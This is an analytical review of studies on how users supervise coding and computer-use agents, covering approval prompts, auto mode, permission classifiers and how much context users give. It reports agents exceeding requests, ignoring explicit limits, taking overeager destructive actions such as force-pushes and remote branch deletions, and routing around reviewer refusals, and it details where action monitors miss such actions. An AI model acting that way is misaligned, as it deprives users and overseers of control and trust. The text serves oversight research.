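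### Asked for limits, people chose to decide later

The group that wrote rules is relevant to task context because a rule is a limit that the user states in advance. Theory suggests that people should state more limits when they expect fewer chances to intervene. When Yan gave the group the chance to state limits, its members postponed most of the decisions, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

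Postponing the decision did not protect them, because they approved excessive actions 67% of the time when the agent later asked. Every private-data action in the study was excessive, so "never" would have had no downside, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. The agent read bank transactions for 17 of the 35 people who had written rules and 12 of the 34 who had approved every action. A rule that sounded cautious could therefore let the agent obtain more personal data.

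It is unclear why people with rules approved more, but they may have felt that the rules had already dealt with the danger. The comparison is also imperfect, because Yan assigned people to groups at random at first but later recruited extra participants only for the group with rules. The four broad categories gave people little room to say what they meant, so someone who wanted the agent to book a taxi but not a lounge pass had little choice but to pick "ask".

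People in all three groups felt highly in control, but those who wrote rules blocked excessive actions about 20 percentage points less often than those asked to approve every action. Zhang and colleagues' participants felt more in control with a risk-contingent agent but did not clearly catch more leaks.

### Watching an agent use a website

Some agents operate a web browser by clicking and typing as a person would, and their users can watch. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied how well people supervise such an agent on websites with dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. One example is a pre-ticked box that signs customers up for marketing.

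Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing eight others. They could pause a recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping ahead. Averaged across the 16 dark patterns, participants avoided the pattern 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when supervising the agent. Avoidance was higher with supervision for ten patterns, equal for four and lower for two. For harmful default settings, it rose from 33% to 80%. The rates for individual patterns are rough because each comes from only about 11 people.

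Supervising an agent can therefore produce better results than doing the work without one. The better results were partly due to Operator, which the researchers chose because it had avoided more dark patterns than the five other agents they tested. Participants also tended to stop a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which protected them from dark patterns they had not recognised. When the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, they almost always examined the action first. Such requests were much rarer than in Anthropic's experiment.

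People supervising the agent looked only at what it had picked and missed the rest of the page, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Participants said they had noticed no dark pattern in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone. With 176 tasks of each kind, that difference could be due to chance, but the interviews also suggest that supervisors noticed less. One participant said of the alternatives to the agent's choice, "I did not even see other ones."

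Watching an agent closely does not always keep people aware of what it is doing. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants followed the agent's actions closely, but many lost track of whether it was running, stuck or waiting for them. Seven missed quick actions, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, and could not accurately recall what the agent had done. Eight of Tang and colleagues' participants had similar trouble switching between the agent's written plan and the web page, and 13 had to guess why it made its choices.

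Users who see only the agent's choice also have less reason to say what they would have preferred. One participant accepted the bin bags Operator selected, then went back to the website and realised the bags might be too small. The size they wanted was task context they could have given at any point, but they did not think of it until they saw the other bags.

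## Usage data on how people supervise coding agents

In the experiments so far, people supervised agents on tasks that researchers had set. Product logs show what people do on their own projects, with their own files at risk. But logs record only actions, so someone who reads everything an agent does and is happy with it looks the same in them as someone who is away from the computer.

### What Anthropic measured

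The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which studied millions of interactions with Claude. The researchers could not read the conversations for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them.

A turn in Claude Code runs from a user's message until Claude finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

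The researchers also looked at how supervision differed with experience, among people who had signed up after 19 September 2025.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (at 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, people who grant more autonomy still pay attention, whereas with automation complacency they would pay less.

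*AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report in The Decoder, gives less weight to the rise in interruptions, noting that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

### Other explanations for the same figures

Longer turns give users more chances to interrupt. Suppose users have a 0.5% chance of interrupting each action, regardless of experience. They would interrupt about 5% of 10-action turns and 9% of 19-action turns. So if experienced users' turns were about twice as long, interruptions could rise as much as they did without any change in attention. Anthropic's post gives turn lengths by date, not by experience, so it doesn't show whether experienced users' turns were longer. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

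The people who stay may also differ from those who leave. For example, 20 of 100 new users might always auto-approve while the other 80 never do. If all 20 stay but only 28 of the 80 do, the share who auto-approve rises from 20% to 42% without anyone changing their habits. The users at the far end of Anthropic's chart were certainly unusual, because they must have averaged about five sessions a day to reach 750 between late September and the study's publication.

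Finally, the two trends may not involve the same sessions. Suppose 40% of experienced users' sessions were auto-approved and all sessions had equally many turns. If these users interrupted 15% of turns in sessions with approval prompts and none in auto-approved sessions, their overall rate would still be 9%, even though they had stopped supervising the sessions where they granted the most autonomy. This is an extreme case, but it can only be ruled out by measuring interruption rates for auto-approved sessions separately.

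A better test would follow the same users over time and count their interruptions per action or per minute of work. Until someone publishes such a test, the shift to monitoring is only a plausible reading of the February data.

### Context that arrives after the work has begun

Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. The table gives the most common reasons.

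| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
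| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users of autonomous agents still give task context, but some of it comes late, in response to the agent's work. If 32% of interruptions supply context or corrections at every level of experience, new users interrupt for this reason in about 1.6% of turns and experienced users in about 2.9%.

These numbers are small, but users can also add context without interrupting. Since the median turn lasts 45 seconds, most users can wait and include it in their next message. Waiting is a much bigger problem in a 45-minute turn, because the agent may do a lot of work based on a wrong assumption before it stops.

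The agent also prompts users to share context when it stops on its own. In almost half of these stops, it either offered a choice or asked about an unclear request, and both call for preferences that the user may not have thought to state. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But a user who answers a request for credentials gives the agent more access without saying anything about what they want.

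Late context may or may not be good enough, depending on what the agent has already done. A programmer who sees the agent editing the wrong file can interrupt, explain and undo the edit. A user who sees "R. Patel moved to Friday" can explain just as clearly, but the hospital may already have given away the Thursday slot. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the actions it sampled from other companies' agents as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Nearly half of the sampled actions were in software engineering, though, and an agent that handles correspondence would presumably take many more irreversible actions.

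### Less human involvement in harder tasks

That sample consisted of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) made through Anthropic's API, which lets other companies build Claude into their own products. Claude judged that a human was involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

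Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users who give agents more independence. It could not check the second explanation because it does not know how experienced its customers' users are.

Both percentages are rough. The researchers checked Claude's judgements and found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. But a customer's staff may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The comparison also treats each tool call separately, so it cannot show whether a person was present at the few steps that mattered most.

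Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found a steeper drop in supervision as turns got longer, based on Claude Code data from companies that use Jellyfish's software. It rated supervision as low when the user was active for no more than 30% of a turn. Supervision was low in 9% of the shortest group of turns and 83% of the longest group, which contained one in a thousand turns.

Much of that drop occurs because supervision is measured as a share of the turn's length. Three minutes of typing takes up 60% of a five-minute turn but 5% of an hour-long one, so the same amount of typing counts as high supervision in the first and low supervision in the second. The measure also misses people who watch without typing, and Jellyfish Research cannot tell whether a user who typed was interrupting the agent or giving it more context.

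Anthropic's staff also intervened less over time. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This decline is compatible with the rise in interruptions among experienced users outside the company, because that rise was measured per turn rather than per session and in different people.

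If people check less as an agent improves, interventions should fall. Whether they fell by the right amount depends on how many failures remained, which can't be determined from a doubled success rate alone. If success rose from 30% to 60%, failures fell by 43%, about as much as interventions did (39%). If it rose from 10% to 20%, failures fell by only 11%, and staff were intervening much less often for each failure. Anthropic's post reports the doubling but not the rates, and the intervention figure seems to cover sessions of every difficulty.

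### Developers who publish their sessions

Researchers outside the AI companies can rarely see such logs. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had chosen to publish. They analysed supervision only in the Claude Code sessions, to allow comparison with Anthropic's study.

Users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. The rate stayed steady over the months of the study, which does not contradict the rise Anthropic found. Individual users could have interrupted more often over time while a continuing flow of newcomers kept the overall rate steady.

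Much supervision takes place after a turn ends. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, about ten times as often as they interrupted it. Studies that count only interruptions therefore miss most corrections and most of the context they contain.

Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code they kept as when they wrote more of it themselves. But the code written almost entirely by the agent had more security flaws. A scanning program found 0.47 new flaws per thousand lines in it, compared with 0.15 when person and agent shared the writing and 0.12 when the person wrote everything. The developers and projects also differed, so autonomy may not be the cause. Still, the contrast is a reason not to treat frequent corrections as proof of good oversight, since people may correct only the problems they can see.

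Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but Baumann and colleagues found the opposite. In the published sessions they studied, Claude asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The two studies cover different users and periods, and perhaps define a question differently. If the lower figure is typical, users have to notice for themselves that the agent lacks information, which is harder than answering a question.

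These developers may not be typical either. They volunteered early to use a logging tool, and people who know that strangers can read their sessions may supervise more carefully than usual.

### What developers say about their own supervision

Logs cannot show why people intervene or whether they read what they approve, but surveys provide some of this information. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Similarly, in a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% said they interrupt or redirect agents during the work, and 52% said they check the result afterwards.

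The reasons people gave for intervening were mostly about what they wanted:

| Reason for intervening | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than they had asked | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it should not touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

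This fits Anthropic's data, in which a large share of interruptions supply context. It also suggests that approval prompts, which mostly concern individual commands and files, come at a different point from the problems that most often make developers step in.

In the survey, 64% of developers said that, when prompted, they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who reviewed code carefully, 61% said the same. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access.

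This result seems to count against the idea that people replace one kind of oversight with another, but the survey did not test the replacement Anthropic has in mind. A developer who skims prompts because they are watching the whole session would seem careless from their answer to the question about prompts. Wu and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it for later studies. They also found that differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in autonomy and differences between kinds of work for only 2%, so many people may set permissions by habit rather than by what a task puts at risk.

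People probably overstate how much attention they pay. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, while 21% said they approved by default and 34% said they had become less careful over time.

### Several agents at once

Monitoring also gets harder when one person runs several agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in one week of June 2026. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran more than one agent at a time. Inside the company, only 11% of users kept to one, and 29% ran five or more at once at some point that week.

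The 1% of OpenAI's staff who used agents most recently each ran at least 71 hours of agent work in an average day. A person who spent 16 waking hours watching one agent at a time could see less than a quarter of that. These users must therefore choose which work to look at or rely on the agents to alert them. The study does not report how often they approved or interrupted anything, so it shows that their attention was limited but not how they used it.

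Microsoft has published data on a much larger group, though the purpose was to understand computing load. *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, by Liu, Qiu and colleagues, analyses 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026. It describes users sending occasional messages, each of which sets off a long loop of work by the agent. Sessions in the sample average about 59 calls to a language model, which gives a rough idea of how many steps a user would face if they tried to follow each one.

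### Prompts, plans and permission settings

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts by August 2026. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. If Anthropic calculated both figures the same way, the refusal rate had fallen by more than half.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. If 97% of the proposed actions were fine, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. The refusal rate could likewise have fallen because the agent improved or because users paid less attention.

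Users were much more likely to reject plans than single commands, turning down 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely. They may, but a plan also contains more to object to. If users had a 3% chance of objecting to each decision, they would reject a plan with 16 decisions about 39% of the time, even without extra scrutiny.

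Plans seem to be a better occasion for users to give task context than requests to run a single command, which mostly prompt a yes. A plan to "clear Thursday by moving four meetings" prompts the user to say, before anything has moved, which meeting has to stay.

Many users had also set Claude Code to show fewer permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. In June, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run automatically. Many of those rules were very broad, such as one allowing every Python command, which lets Claude Code do almost anything.

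Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff had also allowed all commands beginning with "python" to run without a prompt, and that users frustrated by prompts switch to a mode with no enforced limits. Both groups still appear in the logs as users of a product with approval prompts, although they see few prompts.

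### Automatic checking becomes the default

Both companies responded by having a model answer most of the approval prompts. OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in April 2026. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area where Codex may work freely. Without Auto-review, the other 720 would each have interrupted the user. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way to proceed after four of the refusals, and the user heard about the other three.

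That removes nearly all the interruptions and occasions to add context. A user who mentions one new fact at each of the three remaining stops supplies as much context as one who previously mentioned a new fact at every 240th prompt. Many of the lost prompts were for ordinary network requests and simple scripts, where people probably had little to add, so the loss may be small. Trębacz and colleagues measured whether the reviewer stops dangerous actions but did not measure whether users share less context.

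Anthropic first offered its equivalent, auto mode, as an optional preview. It became the default in Claude Code in August, but users and administrators who had fixed another setting kept theirs, and large organisations and API customers still had to turn auto mode on. If the permission classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The preview version also encouraged Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so it could remove some of the agent's own requests for context as well as the approval prompts.

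Anthropic supported the change with data from real use as well as its test with paid testers. It examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and looked for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

That comparison favours auto mode, but users had chosen which mode to work in, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall (about 7 sessions per 100,000 against 6). The announcement does not include the flagging rates. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that automatic checks are better than constant requests for approval, but worried about malicious instructions hidden in material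 the agent reads.

Anthropic later extended the auto mode default to most Claude apps, so it now applies to many more kinds of users than the February study covered. The people in that study were mostly programmers, who can test an agent's work before they release it, and those who auto-approved had chosen to, often after hundreds of sessions. A new user who asks Claude to rearrange a week of meetings now starts without approval prompts and without that experience. Anthropic cautioned in February that users might move towards monitoring more slowly, or in a different way, when the work is harder to check.

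The new default changed how much autonomy agents have for many users who did not choose the change. Anthropic could compare customers whose default changed on 14 August with those whose default did not, before and after that date. The groups differ in other ways, but the comparison would avoid much of the self-selection in the February figures. It could show whether people interrupt more once the prompts disappear and whether they put more into their first message.

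## Usage data on how much people tell coding agents

Interruption figures are the same for a user who gives an agent a page of instructions and one who writes a single line, if neither ever interrupts. Several studies of real sessions have looked at what users tell coding agents, but they cover only task context and don't count the personal data users share.

### Who makes the decisions

The largest study is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, while execution decisions concern which files to change, what code to write, which language to use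 and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

Planning decisions overlap heavily with task context, so the 70% figure suggests that users still say most of what they want. But the figure is a share of decisions, so it doesn't measure how much users tell the agent. A user who makes seven of ten planning decisions gets the same score as one who makes 70 of 100, though the second has told the agent far more. The list probably also misses limits that the user had in mind but never mentioned, because they don't appear in the transcript.

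Claude took about 10 actions per prompt on average, but the number varied a lot between kinds of session.

| Kind of session | Claude's actions per prompt |
|---|---|
| The user made over 80% of execution decisions | About 8 |
| Claude made over 80% of planning decisions | About 16 |
| Claude rated the user a novice at the task | About 5 |
| Claude rated the user an expert at the task | About 12 |

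Claude worked about twice as long between prompts when it controlled the planning as when the user controlled the execution. That fits the idea that long runs go with less direction, but the cause could run either way. Users who give little direction may let Claude work longer, or longer runs may simply contain more decisions, which Claude makes because nobody else is there to make them. A better comparison would be with sessions where the user controlled the planning, but Anthropic's post doesn't give that figure. Anthropic also left out non-interactive use, where people probably have the least contact with the agent.

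### Longer runs for more expert users

The figures for novices and experts suggest the opposite, since Claude did more per prompt for the users who seemed to know most about the task. Claude rated expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong.

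The expertise rating depends partly on how precise a person's instructions are, so the study is not independent evidence that experts give more precise instructions. The rating does not include the number of actions per prompt, however. Claude took more actions per prompt for people who directed, checked and corrected it well, which counts against the idea that long runs come mainly from users who say little.

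The evidence is weaker than the raw gap between experts (12 actions) and novices (five) suggests. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that comes to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% before the adjustment. Much of the gap seems to reflect differences in what experts work on and which models they use. A detailed prompt may also ask for several things at once, which would lead to more actions without giving the agent more freedom on each task.

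Measuring experience without looking at prompts avoids the built-in link. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter summary of research by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, reports that developers with one standard deviation more work experience were 1.6 percentage points more likely to discuss a plan with the agent before any coding began. The direction is the same, but the difference is small.

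### Interruptions per action

In Anthropic's February study, newer users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users interrupted 9%. These rates might be read differently if newer users' turns have five actions, like those of novices, and experienced users' turns have 12, like those of experts.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in 100 turns | 500 | 1,200 |
| Interruptions in 100 turns | 5 | 9 |
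| Interruptions per 100 actions | 1 | 0.75 |
| User messages per 100 actions | 20 | 8.3 |

Interruptions would then rise by 80% per turn but fall by 25% per action. The two groups would interrupt equally often per action if experienced users' turns had nine actions, so the result depends on a fairly small difference in turn length.

The number of messages falls more than the number of interruptions. To give as much context per action as a less experienced user, an experienced user would have to put 2.4 times as much context into each message. They may not need to, because many of an agent's actions only read files or run tests, and one clear limit can cover all of those.

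This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines length of use from one study with rated expertise from another. An engineer who has completed 750 sessions counts as a beginner when they first ask about an unfamiliar programming language, and the accountant could earn an expert rating in their first week.

### What real prompts contain

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) studied the first message of each session in SWE-chat, a collection of published coding-agent sessions that Baumann and colleagues assembled. They kept 718 messages that people had written themselves to ask for a bug fix or a feature. In 88% of these, users described the problem or the feature and added at most a little extra, such as a link or a date. In only about 5% did users say how the program should behave once the bug was fixed, or why they wanted the feature.

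The researchers then tested whether the missing information matters. They wrote several versions of 381 programming tasks, varying the wording and the information given but keeping the correct solution the same. When the prompts were as sparse as real ones, the average solve rate across seven models was 6.4 percentage points lower than with the original descriptions.

| Information added to the prompt | Effect on the share of tasks solved |
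|---|---|
| What the program should do (bug fixes) | Up 8 points |
| Why the user wants the feature (feature requests) | Up by as much as 7 points |
| Steps that reproduce the bug | No measurable benefit |
| Details of the user's software and system | No measurable benefit |

An agent can often learn how a program fails by running it, but running it won't reveal what the user wants. The most useful information was therefore what only the user could supply, and most users left it out. But Kim and colleagues had no separate category for limits, such as files the agent must not touch, so their figures do not show how often users leave out such limits.

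*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 74,998 messages from 899 developers who used the assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot inside a code editor. In about 6% of messages, developers told the assistant how to behave, for example "only analyze; do not modify the code". This figure slightly overstates how often developers set limits, because it also includes messages that leave a choice to the assistant, such as "you decide".

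Such instructions appeared in 7.5% of opening messages and 5.9% of later ones. Because sessions averaged about 6.5 messages, roughly four in five of these instructions came after the opening. If users send a more autonomous agent far fewer later messages, they would have to state many more limits at the start to give the same number overall.

Some sessions looked a little like what one would expect if people write fuller openings when they plan to leave an agent alone. Among the 4,864 sessions with at least four messages, the researchers found a group of 460 that typically began with a substantial instruction, followed by messages such as "continue" or "go on". About 12% of the messages in this group told the assistant how to behave, twice the overall rate. But the groups overlapped a lot, and the researchers left out command-line agents such as Claude Code, which usually work with less direction.

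In the logs, the length of a message is a poor guide to how much context it contains. Opening messages in *Programming by Chat* averaged 1,003 characters and later ones 499, which suggests that people explain more at the start. But messages with pasted error logs had a median of 718 characters, while those that supplied facts for the assistant to use had a median of 162. Even the sparse requests in *RealSWE* averaged 1,427 characters.

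A short opening message can also rely on instructions given elsewhere, so a message of ten words may come with several pages of context. Many projects contain files of standing instructions that the agent reads at the start, and Kim and colleagues did not count these. Developers in *Programming by Chat* also asked the assistant to write planning documents for later use, and often continued the same task in a new chat.

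People do not seem to stop giving detailed directions when they hand over nearly all the coding. Baumann and colleagues sorted users' behaviour in each session into types. The most common was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and makes precise corrections. It was also the most common type (37%) in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that users kept. Users typed more per line of finished code in those sessions too, but that measure is biased towards them because people who share the coding don't have to describe the lines they write themselves.

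### Missing instructions and ignored ones

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what developers complained about in 20,574 sessions from SWE-chat and another public source. If users' silence were the main cause of failures, most complaints should concern things they had forgotten to say. A model searched for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass removed claims that the transcript did not support. The model sorted the remaining 16,118 failures by likely cause, assigning two causes to some.

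| Likely cause | All failures | Assistants in a code editor | Command-line agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent did not follow a clear instruction | 36% | 30% | 49% |
| The log does not show the cause | 27% | 29% | 23% |
| The instruction was vague, incomplete or inconsistent | 15% | 18% | 11% |
| The agent acted before it knew enough about the project | 11% | 12% | 10% |
| The agent did more than the user asked | 9% | 11% | 7% |
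| The agent lost earlier context | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| The agent's defaults overrode an explicit limit | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Failures to follow clear instructions were more than twice as common as failures from poor instructions. For example, one developer asked for a minimal database change and the agent did a full migration. Another developer gave too little context, asking only "could we paginate?", and got a page that scrolls forever when they had apparently wanted page buttons.

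Fuller instructions would therefore not have prevented most of these failures. A user who writes "Leave ten o'clock on Thursday alone" could still lose the R. Patel appointment. Only 11 failures were hard to reverse, and most of those involved agents that crossed explicit limits on what they were allowed to do.

The 15% figure probably understates the harm from missing instructions, because the researchers could only count failures that users complained about. Users can easily miss a breach of a limit they never stated, since they are less likely to be looking for it. The causes assigned to failures are also rough judgements. Two human experts agreed on the cause in 65% of a sample, and the model matched their final answer in 72%.

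Poor instructions caused a smaller share of failures for command-line agents than for agents in code editors. If autonomy made people say less, that share should be larger, because command-line agents usually take on broader tasks with less supervision. But the two settings differ in their agents and tasks as well as in autonomy. Failures of every kind were also less frequent on the command line, at about 5 per 100 user messages, compared with 13 in code editors. That comparison favours the command line because each message there probably sets off more work.

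### Do users repeat themselves or add something new?

A correction may give the agent context it lacked, or it may repeat what the user has already said. In about four in ten of the failures, the agent had ignored, lost or overridden something the user had told it, so a correction would mostly have repeated that. One user in SWE-chat asked an agent to update a project's README file, interrupted it when it started running installation commands, and resent the request word for word.

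That is an inference from the causes, since none of these studies separates repeated instructions from new ones. Baumann and colleagues' category for corrections includes both "I said X not Y", which repeats an instruction, and "actually, let's do X instead", which gives a new one. Their finding that users push back after almost half of prompts therefore shows that users are somewhat attentive, but not how much new information they give the agent.

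Users may give more new context when an agent presents a plan. In 14.7% of interrupted turns in SWE-chat, the agent's last step before the interruption was presenting a finished plan, though this step made up 0.1% of all its tool calls.

Corrections also depend on users noticing the problem. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found a visible resolution for only 1,504 of the failures. The agent fixed 91% of those after the user objected and 3% on its own, and the user took over in the rest.

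### What it would take to follow the same users

No published study appears to have followed the same people as their autonomy settings changed and measured what they wrote. Comparing people who use auto-approve with people who do not is a poor substitute, because users seem to have habits, and any difference could largely reflect the habits they already had. Baumann and colleagues assigned each SWE-chat user the type that fitted most of their sessions, and that type matched an average of 74.5% of a user's sessions. If that average includes the 22% of users with only one session, who match by definition, it overstates how consistent people are.

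Some studies have part of what is needed:

- Anthropic can link a person's Claude Code sessions over time, but its February study reported on approvals and interruptions, not on what users wrote. The June study did assess what they wrote, but had only about 1.7 sessions per person.
- SWE-chat contains the full text of prompts from 589 users, most of whom contributed several sessions. Baumann and colleagues compare sessions by how much of the code the agent wrote, which is different from how much it could do without approval.
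- *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* uses a suitable design, an event study of more than 100,000 developers who adopted successive generations of coding tools, up to autonomous agents. But it measures how much they produced.
- Melas-Kyriazi of Cursor reports that weekly messages per user rose by 44% at 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026. More messages could mean more tasks, with no more said about each.

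Comparing usage before and after Claude Code changed its default mode would be more informative than any of these. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended auto mode as the starting mode to every plan after the August change, which gives researchers a second change to study. They would need to include everyone whose default changed, even people who switched back, because those who stay in auto mode have chosen to. They would also need to record the mode each session actually used, since Claude Code starts in manual mode when auto mode is unavailable.

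Measuring what people write is harder. A useful analysis would count each goal, limit, permission and test of completion that the user states, and record whether it is new and when the user stated it. It would exclude pasted logs, include files of standing instructions, and treat several chats about the same task as one. It would also compare tasks of similar difficulty, because people may give agents harder work once the approval prompts disappear.

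If a user stated no limits, the data would still not show whether the user had none or just didn't mention them. Researchers could ask a sample of users afterwards whether the agent did anything they would have ruled out.

If 7.5% of opening messages normally tell the agent how to behave, a study would need about 5,300 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 9%. It would need more if many sessions came from the same people. SWE-chat has almost 18,000 sessions, but its 589 users are probably too few to divide by plan and date. Anthropic has enough users, and its models already classify transcripts without researchers having to read them.

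## What a software check can do with what the user has said

When a user has stated no limits, a permission classifier can't determine whether the user has none or just didn't mention them. Researchers who study session logs have the same problem, but the classifier has to allow or block the action at once. Missing context can therefore weaken oversight even when software does the checking instead of a person.

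Claude Code's classifier depends heavily on what the user writes because it originally read only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It is instructed to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

### One decision, step by step

Anthropic gives the example, adapted from its log of incidents, of a user who asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. It can exist on the programmer's own computer (a local branch), on a server shared with colleagues (a remote branch), or on both. The agent lists the remote branches, picks out those that match a pattern and proposes a command to delete them. The check then works roughly as follows:

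1. Claude Code decides whether the action needs review. It lets the agent read files and edit the project's own files without one, but sends this command to the classifier.
2. The classifier gives a quick yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. It flags the deletion.
3. The classifier goes over the same material again, this time with reasoning. The command is destructive and irreversible, and no standard exception covers it.
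4. The classifier looks for permission in the user's messages. "Clean up old branches" doesn't mention the server, and the user may have meant only local branches, so the classifier blocks the command.
5. The agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to continue, such as deleting only local branches.

The result at step 4 could change if the user added, "Delete fix-login and old-menu from the server too." According to Anthropic, the user's message has to describe the exact action directly. "Clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the history of a branch on the server (a force-push), but "force-push this branch" does. The user can also make the classifier stricter by writing "don't push", which leads it to block pushes it would normally allow.

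Without an approval prompt, the user has to state such a limit before the agent reaches that point, or rely on the classifier to be cautious.

### What the user's messages add

Anthropic tested the classifier with different inputs. When the classifier also saw the agent's own prose and tool results, it did worse on a set of overeager actions, which went beyond what the user wanted. When it saw only the proposed actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions of any version but also blocked things users had plainly asked for.

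Task context therefore helps this classifier mainly by letting legitimate work through. Without that context, the classifier can't tell a requested deletion from an unrequested one, and the safe choice is to block both. But the classifier can also mistake something in the user's messages for permission.

The error rates that Anthropic first published show a similar trade-off. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Claude Code sessions run by Anthropic's staff, and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The quick first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding the second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more overeager actions through.

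The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or it was discovered afterwards, so the set leaves out actions that crossed a limit without anyone noticing. OpenAI's Auto-review missed about 10% of overeager actions in a test that Trębacz and colleagues describe. The two rates are not comparable because the test cases were synthetic.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user's consent covered the action. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to shared code), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it took the user's earlier approval of something similar as covering the new action. A vague request can therefore be worse than saying nothing about the action, because the classifier can mistake it for approval.

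Later versions have stricter consent rules. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, "you can force-push" is no longer enough, and the user must also name the branch. An approval covers one action unless the user says it is a standing approval. These rules address both kinds of mistake, but Anthropic's August announcement gives no new miss rate for real overeager actions. The classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, but that is a different measure because those commands were clearly dangerous.

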